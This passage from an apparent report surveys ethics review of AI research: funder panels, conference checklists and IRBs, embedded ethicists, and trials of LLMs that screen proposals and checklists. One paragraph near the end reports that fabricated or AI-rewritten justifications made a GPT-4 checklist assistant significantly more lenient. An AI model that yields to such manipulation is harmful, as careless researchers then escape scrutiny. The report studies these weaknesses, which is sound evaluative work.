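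According to Stanford HAI, by November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers and reviewed more than 160 proposals, which accounted for over $67 million in research funds. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realised, after reading the sample risks in the instructions, that someone could use it to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor its users, but the panel encouraged stronger measures. After consulting policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR, which began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

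Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. Applicants must still submit a one-page ESR statement, and the ESR's recommendation is one of seven selection criteria.

National funders could extend the idea to far more projects. NSF already asks applicants for a statement of "broader impacts", but its wording concerns benefits to society. In its letter, Stanford HAI suggested that NSF ask about harm there too, and add one or two reviewers with suitable expertise to its existing panels instead of setting up a separate process. Reviewers would consider the project's potential to harm society and the team's plan for detecting harm and ability to reduce it.

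However, merely adding a question may achieve little. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying to a British funder had to submit a list of risks, including possible environmental, health and societal impacts. Very few applicants discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and some said in interviews that they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. This supports the ESR's decision to give researchers a panel as well as a form.

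### Commitments in European grant contracts

The European Research Council runs a process that Waeiss and colleagues compare to the ESR, but it writes some commitments into the grant contract. Suppose the tutoring researchers had a European grant whose contract included their commitment to keep a teacher in the room. If they later dropped the teacher to suit schools that were short of staff, they would break a term of their funding. At Stanford they would depart from an addendum to their statement, and the consequences would depend on how HAI reacted.

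Contracts could also make researchers more cautious about what they promise. A team may promise something it can easily prove it has done, such as holding four meetings with an advisory group, instead of a more useful but uncertain goal. Contracts also do not bind a company that later copies the published method.

### The NeurIPS impact statement

Researchers who do not need a grant may still need to publish. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), by Partnership on AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CIFAR, explains that major AI conferences play the role that journals play in other fields. Conference organisers can therefore set conditions for both university and company researchers.

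Some computing conferences already judged the ethics of papers that involved users or their data. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM received a paper on internet censorship, based on a study run through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the programme committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude from this case that a research community's ethical oversight suffers when the community has not agreed on its norms.

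In early 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, required every submission to include an impact statement covering both good and bad effects. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the requirement did not apply. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but the organisers did not reject papers for a poor statement alone.

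Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Thirteen papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data sets.

Some researchers reacted with confusion, scepticism or hostility. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-chaired the NeurIPS ethics review in 2021, attributes this to an "over-the-wall" view of research, in which scientists hand their results to engineers, who are responsible for what happens next. She objects that companies now carry out or co-author much of the research, so the two roles are often not clearly separate. Some harms also arise during the research itself, for example from how a team collects its data.

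A more serious objection is that computer scientists may not be competent to write about the future of society. Prunkl and colleagues point out that nobody would ask a social scientist to add a paragraph on whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. A bad paragraph on social effects may also lead readers to conclude that the subject is easy or that the authors have dealt with the risks. But the people who built a method know its technical limits and can often guess its applications before anyone else. An early warning from them gives regulators more time to respond.

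### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, and reviewers flagged 300 papers for ethics review that year. The conference adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024).

The change had drawbacks. Margarita Boyarskaya of New York University told the workshop behind *A Culture of Ethical AI* that checklists tend to ignore differences between technologies and the people they affect. Checklists also limit which harms authors look for. Other participants thought that the prompts helped researchers get started, and the workshop recommended using checklists together with open-ended exercises such as impact statements.

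The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) does not require a "broader impacts" section, but it says authors should still consider negative effects. They may discuss these anywhere in the paper, but the main text is limited to nine pages, so any discussion of harm there leaves less space for technical results.

NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist and warns in its submission template that a paper without one will be rejected before review. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection, but reviewers take the answers into account, and they appear with the published paper. The organisers also tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm, which should reduce the temptation to play it down.

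One question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors should consider the harm a system could do when it works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when people misuse it. They need to point out a negative application only if the path to it is direct. A team that improves image generators should mention deepfakes, but a team that speeds up neural network training in general need not.

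*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) presents a test of whether chatbots give people practical help or only comfort. Ariel and Laban name three risks in their checklist. Readers might take a good score as proof that a chatbot's advice is safe, some users might prefer comfort, and developers who train for high scores might remove empathy that people need. These warnings are specific enough for a careful developer to use. However, teams fill in such a checklist after the test is complete, so their answers can do more to shape how others use the test than how it was designed.

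The Code of Ethics sets the standards behind the checklist. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Teams that create data sets about real people should obtain explicit consent or explain why they could not. Researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Violations can lead to penalties such as revoking a paper's publication.

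If a reviewer or area chair (a senior researcher who oversees the review of a group of papers) suspects a violation, the paper goes to ethics reviewers. The call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026) asked each of them to take up to five papers, mainly between 6 and 20 July. Ethics reviewers comment on the risks and recommend changes, and the authors can reply. Like the ESR panel, they cannot reject anything themselves. In extreme cases, the programme chairs can reject a paper whatever its scientific quality. The organisers describe such rejections as rare, and say that they gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

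### Rules at other conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced ethics review at its 2021 meeting. According to ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing service, authors now answer a checklist when they submit a paper, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. The questions cover where the data came from, whether the people who provided it consented, and whether an ethics committee approved the work.

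One of the sample reviews in ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* concerns researchers who deceived a website's moderators with a false account, copied private posts and released them with the usernames still attached. They had neither the site owners' approval nor the users' consent. Ethics reviewers can judge such a case with some confidence because the harmful acts have already happened, but they would find it harder to predict what a government might do with a better translation system.

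USENIX Security, a computer security conference, set stricter rules for its 2025 meeting. Every submission had to include a section on ethics, and authors who failed to address possible harm risked rejection regardless of the paper's scientific value. The organisers warned that IRB approval would not be enough, since IRBs are not expected to know security research well. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for the Computing Research Association, describes this policy.

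### Who does the reviewing

Cranor and colleagues distinguish three ways to build ethics review into peer review, which place the work on different people.

| Who reviews the ethics | Who bears the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewers, as part of the normal review | Every reviewer | They may lack the expertise, or the time to examine data and code |
| Area chairs or editors | A few senior people | The load becomes heavy if many of their papers need ethics review |
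| A separate ethics committee, for flagged papers only | A small group from several disciplines, plus ordinary reviewers who spot problems | Nobody examines the papers that reviewers fail to flag |

The first and simplest model is that of FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, which expects its reviewers to hold papers to the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery. This is reasonable there, since many of its reviewers study these questions. But a reviewer at a general AI conference may be an expert on optimisation who has never thought about privacy law.

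Cranor and colleagues recommend the third model, which NeurIPS and ACL use. Only the ethics committee needs thorough training, and its members can include philosophers and specialists in privacy or human subjects research. The extra stage can delay a decision, and they warn that a reviewer could abuse it by flagging a paper for the wrong reasons. They also want conferences to publish the number of ethics reviews and their general outcomes. Otherwise authors cannot tell how strictly the organisers apply the rules, and nobody can compare the models. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) similarly called for conferences to try different processes and study their effects.

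### Early review of a few projects or late review of many

The face recognition project shows what each route can change. When the team applies to HAI, it has not yet downloaded two million faces, so its plan is still easy to change. A panel can ask whether the team could use photographs of people who agreed to take part, or build a system that confirms a willing user's identity instead of naming strangers.

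When the team submits its paper to NeurIPS, the data set and the model already exist. Ethics reviewers can ask the authors to justify the lack of consent, withdraw the data set or restrict access to the model. These steps are useful because releasing a model sometimes makes misuse possible. But NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint, an unreviewed public version of the paper, before review. Even if the conference then rejects the paper, the method is already public.

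Funding review sometimes comes too late. One researcher told Bernstein and colleagues that the ESR's comments concerned data the team had already collected. At other times it comes too early, before the team knows what it will find. Conference reviewers, by contrast, can examine what the researchers built.

Publication rules apply after the research is done, but they may also influence how it is conducted. Researchers can read the rules before they start, and a doctoral student who has had to explain missing consent forms is likely to collect them for the next project. This works best for specific requirements, such as paying crowd workers the minimum wage, because a general request to consider society gives researchers less to plan for.

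NeurIPS reaches far more researchers than the ESR. It requires a checklist with every one of its thousands of submissions, while the ESR has reviewed a little over thirty proposals a year on average. But the ESR gives each proposal more expert attention. At least two of its panellists read every proposal that HAI wants to fund, whereas NeurIPS sent only 13 papers to its ethics advisers in 2020. For the rest, NeurIPS relied on the authors' own reflection and on technical reviewers who might not recognise a social harm.

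Expanding either kind of review requires more reviewers. Waeiss and colleagues expect that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would require a great deal of unpaid academic work and could slow down grants. They also fear that a process designed for reflection would turn into a "perfunctory 'ethics checklist'" as it grew. Using a funder's existing reviewers, as Stanford HAI proposed to NSF, would reduce the staffing problem but not the risk of perfunctory review, because hurried reviewers can tick boxes about harm just as applicants can.

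Conferences could review research somewhat earlier. *A Culture of Ethical AI* suggests rolling deadlines and the option to revise and resubmit, so that authors have time to act on criticism instead of rushing to meet a single date. A funder could also ask for the checklist from a project's first paper before releasing the second year's money, which would link the funding and publication conditions. Neither change would affect a company that pays for its own research and doesn't publish the results.

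## The case for placing responsibility with researchers

A funder's panel reads a proposal before the work begins, and conference reviewers read a paper when the work is almost over. Only the researchers are present in between, when someone chooses the data, drops a test for lack of time or decides to release the model. Waeiss and colleagues build on this point in a February 2025 editorial replying to Chapman and colleagues. They share the concern about group harm but reject Chapman and colleagues' proposal that IRBs weigh it. They argue that researchers are the main safeguard of ethical research, and that regulators, community groups and participants should not have to fill that role.

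### The reply to the proposal for wider IRBs

Waeiss and colleagues reply in part that IRBs are overburdened and short of resources, and that their members receive too little training and may not know the regulations they apply. They consider ethics committees ill-equipped to foresee a study's later effects or to deal with the partnerships between companies and universities common in AI. They doubt that a new regulator would do better, because separate bodies communicate poorly and apply rules unevenly. They add that there is still no strong evidence that compliance with IRBs protects participants.

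Chapman and colleagues also want researchers to tell participants about group harm when asking for their consent. Waeiss and colleagues object that refusing to take part does not protect anyone from group harm. Suppose a team is training a model to detect depression from the way people type. A woman who declines keeps her typing out of the data, but if enough people like her take part, the model will work on her anyway, and an employer could use it to screen her. Information scientists call this the "tyranny of the minority".

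Researchers may also warn the wrong group. They tend to use familiar social categories, which may not match the people at risk, and their analysis can create previously unrecognised groups, such as people who pause for a long time between words. Consulting every such group would burden its members. Waeiss and colleagues also think that relying heavily on consent leaves participants to judge whether a study is acceptable, which they think researchers should do.

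These are good reasons not to rely on consent to protect groups from harm. They do not count against wider IRB review, because an IRB that stopped a harmful study would protect the people who declined as well as those who agreed. The case against wider review therefore depends on IRBs' limited capacity and on how researchers behave when they have a committee's backing.

Waeiss and colleagues warn that the focus on IRBs may encourage researchers to outsource their responsibility to the institution that approves the study. For example, a team whose face recognition project lies outside an IRB's remit could treat the board's decision as confirmation that the project is ethical, although the board never considered what the system was for. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) report a mistake of this kind in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*. In a debate after a 2021 conference on computational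 linguistics, several researchers called the field's new ethics review superfluous because they believed that American IRBs already covered all the issues.

However, Rogers and colleagues also cite a count showing that fewer than 0.8% of the studies published in their field since 2006 had sought IRB approval. Most teams had therefore not handed their responsibility to a committee, so excessive trust in approval cannot explain why so many of them said little about harm.

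### Anticipate, reflect, include, respond

Waeiss and colleagues want researchers to think about the consequences of their decisions throughout a project and then act to reduce the harm. An older approach, known as responsible research and innovation, gives this idea more structure. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, set out a widely cited version with four dimensions. They developed it partly through one of the first major British projects on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The typing project shows what each dimension would require:

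- Anticipation means asking early on what the work could lead to, including uses that nobody on the team intends. The team would think about employers and insurers as well as doctors.
- Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and the limits of one's knowledge. The team would ask why it expects typing to reveal illness, and whose typing it has studied.
- Inclusion means bringing in outsiders while the aims are still open. People with depression might say that they want a private warning and fear a score that others can see.
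- Responsiveness means changing course in light of what the team has learned. The team might redesign the tool to run only on the user's own phone, or give up the project.

Responsiveness is the hardest of these, because a team can write a thoughtful account of possible misuse and still change nothing. It depends on institutions as well as on individuals' good intentions. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, point out that Stilgoe and colleagues were largely concerned with governance, meaning how institutions steer innovation. A doctoral student who concludes that the typing project should stop needs a supervisor and a funder who will accept that conclusion.

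### Ethicists inside research teams

McLennan and colleagues propose embedded ethics, a practice that brings ethics closer to daily technical work. Ethicists and developers of medical AI address ethical issues together from the planning stage onwards. Ideally, an ethicist belongs to the team. If the project cannot afford this, an ethicist from elsewhere can regularly join its development meetings. McLennan and colleagues think it is not enough to call in an ethicist only when the team notices a problem, because the team may overlook problems or gloss over them.

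At the start, the team agrees how often these exchanges will take place, who will attend and who will make the final decisions. The lead developer can make those decisions alone, or the team can make them together. The team also needs a procedure for disagreements between ethicists and developers. The ethicist Jeantine Lunshof has worked this way for years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended laboratory meetings, co-authored papers and helped draft research protocols.

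Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, describe seven health AI projects they have joined since 2019, when they piloted embedded ethics at the Technical University of Munich. During preparation, the embedded researcher studies the project, works out whom it will affect and agrees on a role with the team. During the project, the researcher attends meetings, interviews colleagues and outsiders, checks the data for bias and agrees on changes with the engineers and doctors. At the end, the researcher checks what the team has done about the issues and makes sure it reports the remaining limitations.

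An ethicist, a doctor and two software engineers were developing software to advise on moral dilemmas in medical institutions, and they looked for relevant facts that it might leave out. Estimates of how long a treatment would extend a patient's life were not enough, so the team added the patient's likely quality of life afterwards. In another project, researchers tested models that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. The models performed differently for men and women, and the gap was wider among old patients than among young ones, which particularly disadvantaged old women. Testing by sex alone would have hidden the size of that disadvantage.

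A project on robots for the care of older adults relied more on conversation. Nursing students who discussed planned systems suggested arrangements the research team had not considered. At a later workshop, nurses and robotics engineers built a model care robot from Lego bricks and then agreed on principles for responsible research, which guided the project.

These accounts come from the embedded researchers themselves and do not show what the teams would have done without them. An older scheme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, provides some support. It places social scientists or humanities scholars in laboratories to question researchers about their decisions. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of the scheme found changes in what laboratory researchers considered and did.

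Embedded ethicists often have little power. McLennan and colleagues warn that large investments in medical AI can leave ethicists ranked far below the people who make the decisions. Those people may decide without considering the ethics thoroughly, or may use the arrangement to avoid responsibility. A research team can leave ethical judgment to an embedded ethicist as easily as to an IRB.

### Exercises and checklists for authors

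Most teams will not have an ethicist, so researchers have also designed aids that authors can use without one. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) is a set of exercises on the limitations of machine learning research, meaning drawbacks in a study's design or execution that could weaken its conclusions. Researchers work through the exercises while writing a paper, alone or as a group. The full set takes at least an hour and 45 minutes.

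1. The authors consider where limitations could have come from: constraints such as lack of time, experiments that failed, and their own decisions about matters such as data and metrics.
2. They list the specific limitations of the study, using a table of seven common types. These include results that do not hold in other settings and vulnerability to mistakes and misuse.
3. For each limitation, they note what they could have done instead and what different readers need to know about it. Those readers include people whom a system based on the research might affect.
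4. They draft the text for the paper.

One participant in the design study had tested a model only on Western music. The researcher could have written two more pages about the data set's cultural narrowness and its effects on society, but thought machine learning readers would find them a waste of time. The third step would have made the researcher also consider other readers, such as musicians whose work the system might handle badly.

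Smith and colleagues distinguish a study's limitations from its broader impacts, but the two often overlap in practice. A hospital that reads an inflated claim about a diagnostic model may use the model on patients for whom it does not work. An honest account of the limitations reduces that risk without requiring researchers to predict the future of medicine. Prediction was more controversial among the participants. One feared that speculative warnings would discourage useful research, and compared them to untested health warnings for pregnant women that lasted for decades.

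Thirty researchers helped to develop the exercises, but only four tried a near-final version on papers they were preparing to submit. All four felt better prepared to write about limitations. This is encouraging, but the test was far too small to show that papers improve. Several interviewees said they would have made different decisions if they had thought about limitations earlier. The exercises might therefore do more good at the design stage, when the team with the Western music could still have looked for other recordings.

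Rogers and colleagues proposed a checklist for research on language, which often relies on text that people wrote for other purposes. Authors complete it voluntarily, once for each data set, and attach it to the paper as an appendix for reviewers and later readers. If they are reusing data, they explain why they chose it and whether their use fits its licence and original purpose. If they are releasing new data, they report:

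- their legal basis for using it, especially if they did not obtain consent;
- how they collected it, and how they ensured fair pay for anyone who wrote or labelled it;
- which population it comes from and which population it should represent;
- how they store personal information, and what harm could follow if readers can find the original writers through a web search;
- the conditions under which others may safely reuse the data or models; and
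- whether an ethics committee approved the collection, or why no approval was necessary.

The condition on reuse addresses a loophole. A university team may gain access to data for research, train a model on it and then publish the model under a licence that allows commercial use. A company could then benefit from data it could not have obtained itself.

Rogers and colleagues encourage researchers to use their ethics committees as well as the checklist. Committees examine plans, and their reasoning usually stays inside the institution. A published checklist would mainly make researchers explain in public why they thought their use of the data was justified, where others can read and dispute their reasons. It does not settle what counts as fair pay or sensitive data.

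Researchers in companies may have no outside review committee. For them, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, developed a template for assessing a project's effects on society. They designed it with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in such assessments or in responsible computing, then tried it with 15 research interns.

### Training and professional credit

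Researchers can't complete any of these forms well unless they know what kinds of harm to look for. Many universities now build ethics modules into computer science courses, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025). At the University of Toronto, students examine how particular technical choices raise ethical concerns. Studies suggest that students find this approach relevant and engaging, but this does not show how they will behave under pressure to publish. Established researchers need training too. *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, from the British public funder UK Research and Innovation, lists training in ethical risks among the priorities that emerged from a project on ethics committees.

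Mary L. Gray, who chairs the ethics review programme at Microsoft Research, would make some of this learning part of ordinary work. In the podcast episode *Research and AI with Mary L. Gray, PhD* (2024), from Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research (PRIM&R), she recommends several layers of peer review, with colleagues discussing ethics alongside technical questions before a formal committee becomes involved. Gray regards ethics as a problem of method, because researchers who lose people's trust also lose access to good data. She is especially concerned about graduate students who try new methods and find that nobody can advise them.

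Waeiss and colleagues would also change what universities and funders reward. Tenure and promotion committees would consider how ethically a candidate conducts research. Funders would pay extra when a team's plan for reducing harm is expensive. In the face recognition example, the extra money could pay for photographs of people who had consented to take part.

### Objections and replies

Researchers who join a voluntary scheme may be those who need it least. Lange and colleagues ran more than 70 workshops with Google engineering teams between 2019 and 2025 to discuss invented scenarios about the future effects of technology. They acknowledge that the teams volunteered and that the results were not formally measured. Smith and colleagues suspect that their own participants were more open about limitations than most machine learning researchers.

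Lange and colleagues reply that mandatory review and ethical frameworks do not by themselves make engineers deliberate. In their experience, engineers take part seriously when they find the exercise credible. It has to bear on their own work, give junior members a voice and leave the team in charge of its commitments. The facilitators need to understand the technology, and the engineers must see ethical reflection as supporting their goals. This last condition also has a drawback, because a workshop that has to support a project is poorly suited to deciding that the project should stop.

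Career incentives are a more serious problem. More than half of the participants in the study by Smith and colleagues mentioned the fear that reviewers would reject a paper for admitting its limitations. One left out limitations that could harm society because other machine learning papers did not discuss such effects. Doctoral students at Stanford's AI laboratory described similar pressures in The Gradient, an online magazine, when ethics sections in papers were still new. Nobody had told them to discuss ethics openly or given them an incentive to do so. They recommended measures such as ethics sections and controlled access to data sets, but conceded that these might hurt a paper's chances. They therefore wanted conferences to change peer review, which amounts to making ethical reflection a condition of publication.

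Training also probably cannot make researchers competent to judge social harm. McLennan and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect that competence of all developers, because learning to apply ethical principles to a wide range of cases takes intensive study. This is a good argument for putting ethicists in teams, but few trained ethicists work in technology companies. A short course may still teach researchers to recognise when they need help.

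Even a well-trained researcher who has spent three years on a model has a strong motive to conclude that misuse is unlikely. Waeiss and colleagues offer Stanford's ESR as a model, in which researchers do not make this judgement alone. Its panel can insist on answers because the funder withholds the money until researchers provide them. The best-developed example of researchers taking responsibility therefore depends on outside pressure.

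*When Intent Isn't Enough* (Impact Ethics, 2026), a commentary on research that people can use for both good and harm, focuses on how individual researchers share responsibility for the risks with other actors. A conscientious team cannot control what a company does with its published method, and a funder may have wanted the work for exactly that use.

Waeiss and colleagues concede that the schemes they favour are hard to scale without turning into the box-ticking they want to escape. To address this, they propose rewarding ethical conduct, but a promotion committee would need evidence of it. The easiest evidence to collect is a completed form or a training certificate, and a researcher who quietly abandoned a harmful project would have nothing to show. Extra grant money is easier to tie to real changes, because a funder can check whether the team used it to obtain consent or test for bias.

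## The case for AI tools that help with ethical reflection and review

Ethicists and review panels can advise only a small share of research teams, but an LLM can comment on a proposal in under a minute. Researchers have proposed three uses for this ability:

- An LLM can give researchers feedback before they submit a project for review. Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, and Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, argue for this.
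- An LLM can screen applications for a committee, looking for gaps and errors. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research*, tested four LLMs with this use in mind.
- An LLM can take over part of the committee's judgement, for example by drafting an assessment of risks and benefits. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, set out a detailed plan for this.

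None of these researchers would let an LLM approve or reject a study, but they disagree about how much of the work leading up to that decision an LLM should do.

### EthicAlly

Austrian law regulates ethics review for biomedical research but not for social science, so some social scientists cannot find a committee to review their work even when a funder or journal requires ethics approval. Grohmann heads the research ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a publicly funded Austrian research institution that also advises outside researchers. As demand for this advice grew, Grohmann built EthicAlly, a prototype that automates some of it.

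The user selects a field of research and a country, then pastes in the proposal. EthicAlly sends all this to Claude Sonnet 4, an LLM from Anthropic, together with a prompt (written instructions) that the user does not see. Claude wrote the first version of the prompt after Grohmann listed what the report should contain. Grohmann suspected that the model could best judge what information it would need, but did not test its prompt against one written by a person. Later versions added the Nuremberg Code, because of Austria's historical responsibility, and an instruction to consider a study's effects on marginalised communities.

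The report arrives after 30 to 60 seconds and opens with a disclaimer. It checks the proposal against six essential principles, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and, where relevant, against six others, such as cultural sensitivity. It then lists possible problems, suggests remedies and gives a risk score from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

For the main test, Grohmann had another model, ChatGPT-4o, write 25 fictional proposals, each with an ethical problem built in. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the ward he ran. The proposal promised written consent and assured patients that refusing would not affect their care. EthicAlly scored it 5, because patients who depend on a doctor cannot easily refuse him, and recommended that an independent researcher recruit and interview them. EthicAlly identified the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals, including some that disguised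 attempts at conversion therapy. It missed the problem in a plan to encourage homeless people to take jobs, which Grohmann considered an attempt to make them conform.

The result is promising, but every proposal contained a problem, so the test measured how often EthicAlly missed problems and not how often it raised false alarms. A tool that objected to every proposal would have done just as well. Grohmann also acknowledges that proposals written by an LLM may lack the errors and complexity of real ones.

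EthicAlly worked well on one case that a standard medical template would have handled badly. The proposal described fieldwork with undocumented migrants hiding from the police, for whom a signed consent form could be dangerous. Its report accepted spoken consent through an interpreter and suggested that the researchers ask for it again as the fieldwork went on.

Grohmann confines EthicAlly to advising researchers before they submit a proposal, because LLMs sometimes invent facts, can assess the same proposal differently, and reach conclusions in ways nobody can fully inspect. If a flawed assessment led to harm, it could therefore be unclear who was responsible. These faults matter less when the tool only advises, because researchers can reject the advice and a committee still examines the proposal.

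As a safeguard, EthicAlly tells users to consult their ethics committee, but some of the people who need the tool most have no access to one and may have nobody to correct its advice.

### Two ethicists and ten LLM reports

Hey and colleagues compared LLMs with people on a proposal adapted from a real project that one co-author's research group had planned. The group wanted to study "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products on social media. It would collect YouTube and TikTok videos with hashtags such as #tweenbeauty, obtain transcripts and use several programs, including ChatGPT, to trace how language about make-up had changed since 2020. The only personal identifiers it would collect were public usernames. The university's IRB had ruled the study exempt after its staff checked the precautions. Early feedback could be especially useful for such a project because no full committee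 will examine it.

Two ethicists independently reviewed the 1,700-word proposal. One had worked on the ethics of clinical trials for more than ten years, and the other was a philosophy professor with more than five years on ethics committees. Hey and colleagues asked each ethicist to write 500 to 1,000 words without consulting other sources. They gave almost the same instructions to the free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran each model five times. They then sorted the issues in all twelve reports into categories.

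| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o reports (of 5) | Claude reports (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable study population | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons for waiving consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in selecting subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Openness about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance with platform rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
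| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental impact of AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the study has human subjects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan for sharing the findings | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten. Three were the same, so they raised twelve different issues in all, although the paper's text gives eleven. The paper also gives two sets of figures for the plan for sharing the findings. The table uses the set from the text because only that set matches the reported average of 7.6 issues per report for each model.

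All ten LLM reports included the three issues that both ethicists raised, though the instructions made this easier by naming privacy, vulnerable populations and scientific validity as common categories. Seven of the ten also discussed how the team would share its findings without inviting misuse or misinterpretation, which neither ethicist had raised. This issue is close to the question of downstream harm that American IRBs must leave aside.

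The two issues missing from every LLM report were the environmental cost and the basic question of whether the study involved human subjects at all. Hey and colleagues think more runs might have brought these issues up, or that the issues may require judgement the models could not supply without specific prompting.

Repeated runs of the same model produced similar but not identical reports. Two such reports shared only 28% to 40% of their distinct words, but they scored 0.74 to 0.83 out of 1 on a similarity measure that gives more weight to important words. Differences between models were sometimes larger than differences between runs. For example, GPT-4o flagged bias in selecting subjects in every run, and Claude never did. A researcher who used one model once could miss issues that a second model would have raised.

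Every LLM report contained between six and nine issues. Hey and colleagues suspect that this number depends more on the usual length of an LLM's answer than on the ethics of the proposal. They stress that a good review of a harmless study might find no issues. It is therefore unclear whether a long list from an LLM means that a study is risky.

Hey and colleagues present the work as a pilot. It covered a single proposal, and they had no independent standard for deciding whose review was better. They still conclude that researchers could benefit from such feedback now, especially while they are still designing a project.

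### A checklist assistant at NeurIPS

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial, in which authors could have GPT-4 check their NeurIPS checklist answers before the 2024 submission deadline. The software sent the model one checklist question at a time, along with the author's answer, the justification and the paper. Authors received written comments and a green or orange mark for each of the 15 questions. The conference's reviewers never saw the results.

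Authors made 234 submissions covering 184 papers. GPT-4 marked at least eight answers orange, meaning "needs improvement", in every submission, and twelve or more in over half of them. A list this long gives authors little idea of what matters most.

Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. Their expectations had been higher, however, and they may not represent everyone who tried it. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. GPT-4 wrongly treated one study as having human participants because the paper discussed "interpretability".

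Authors most often planned to write fuller justifications on the checklist. Fourteen mentioned this, while six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. Authors who ran a paper through the tool twice often more than doubled the length of a justification. Longer justifications may help reviewers, but they don't change the study itself.

The tool's results were weakest on ethics. Goldberg and colleagues ran it several times on the same papers to see whether its scores were stable. For 14 of the 15 questions, scores varied significantly less between runs on one paper than between different papers. The exception was whether the research followed the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, so an author could not tell whether an orange mark on that question reflected the paper or chance. GPT-4's comments on ethics also strayed into reproducibility.

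Goldberg and colleagues then tried to manipulate the tool and found that justifications rewritten with the help of AI, including fabricated ones, made its assessments significantly more lenient. An author who does this in private gains only a false sense of security. But if a conference or committee used such scores to decide which papers or applications need closer attention, manipulating them would help careless researchers avoid scrutiny.

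### Screening applications for committees

Running an ethics committee is expensive. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites annual costs for American IRBs ranging from about $295,000 to $2.5 million. Much of the work is routine, such as checking that an application is complete and its documents are consistent. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025), a news story in *Science*, reports the hope that LLMs could do this work and leave people more time for difficult ethical questions.

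Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave four LLMs seven medical case studies. According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, each model identified several ethical issues but missed important ones. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan write in their own summary, *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (2024), that several specific prompts worked better than one general prompt on questions such as whether a placebo group was suitable and what risks participants faced. Grohmann notes that a follow-up question such as "how should the consent form be designed?" could usually fix an omission. A committee can build such questions into a standard list, but a newcomer would already have to know what the LLM had left out.

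In a second test, the two researchers gave ten IRB scenarios to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard. Hosseini and colleagues report that the models recognised conflicts of interest and vulnerable populations, but that their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent and they could not reliably handle quorum rules. The researchers did not evaluate the quality of the answers.

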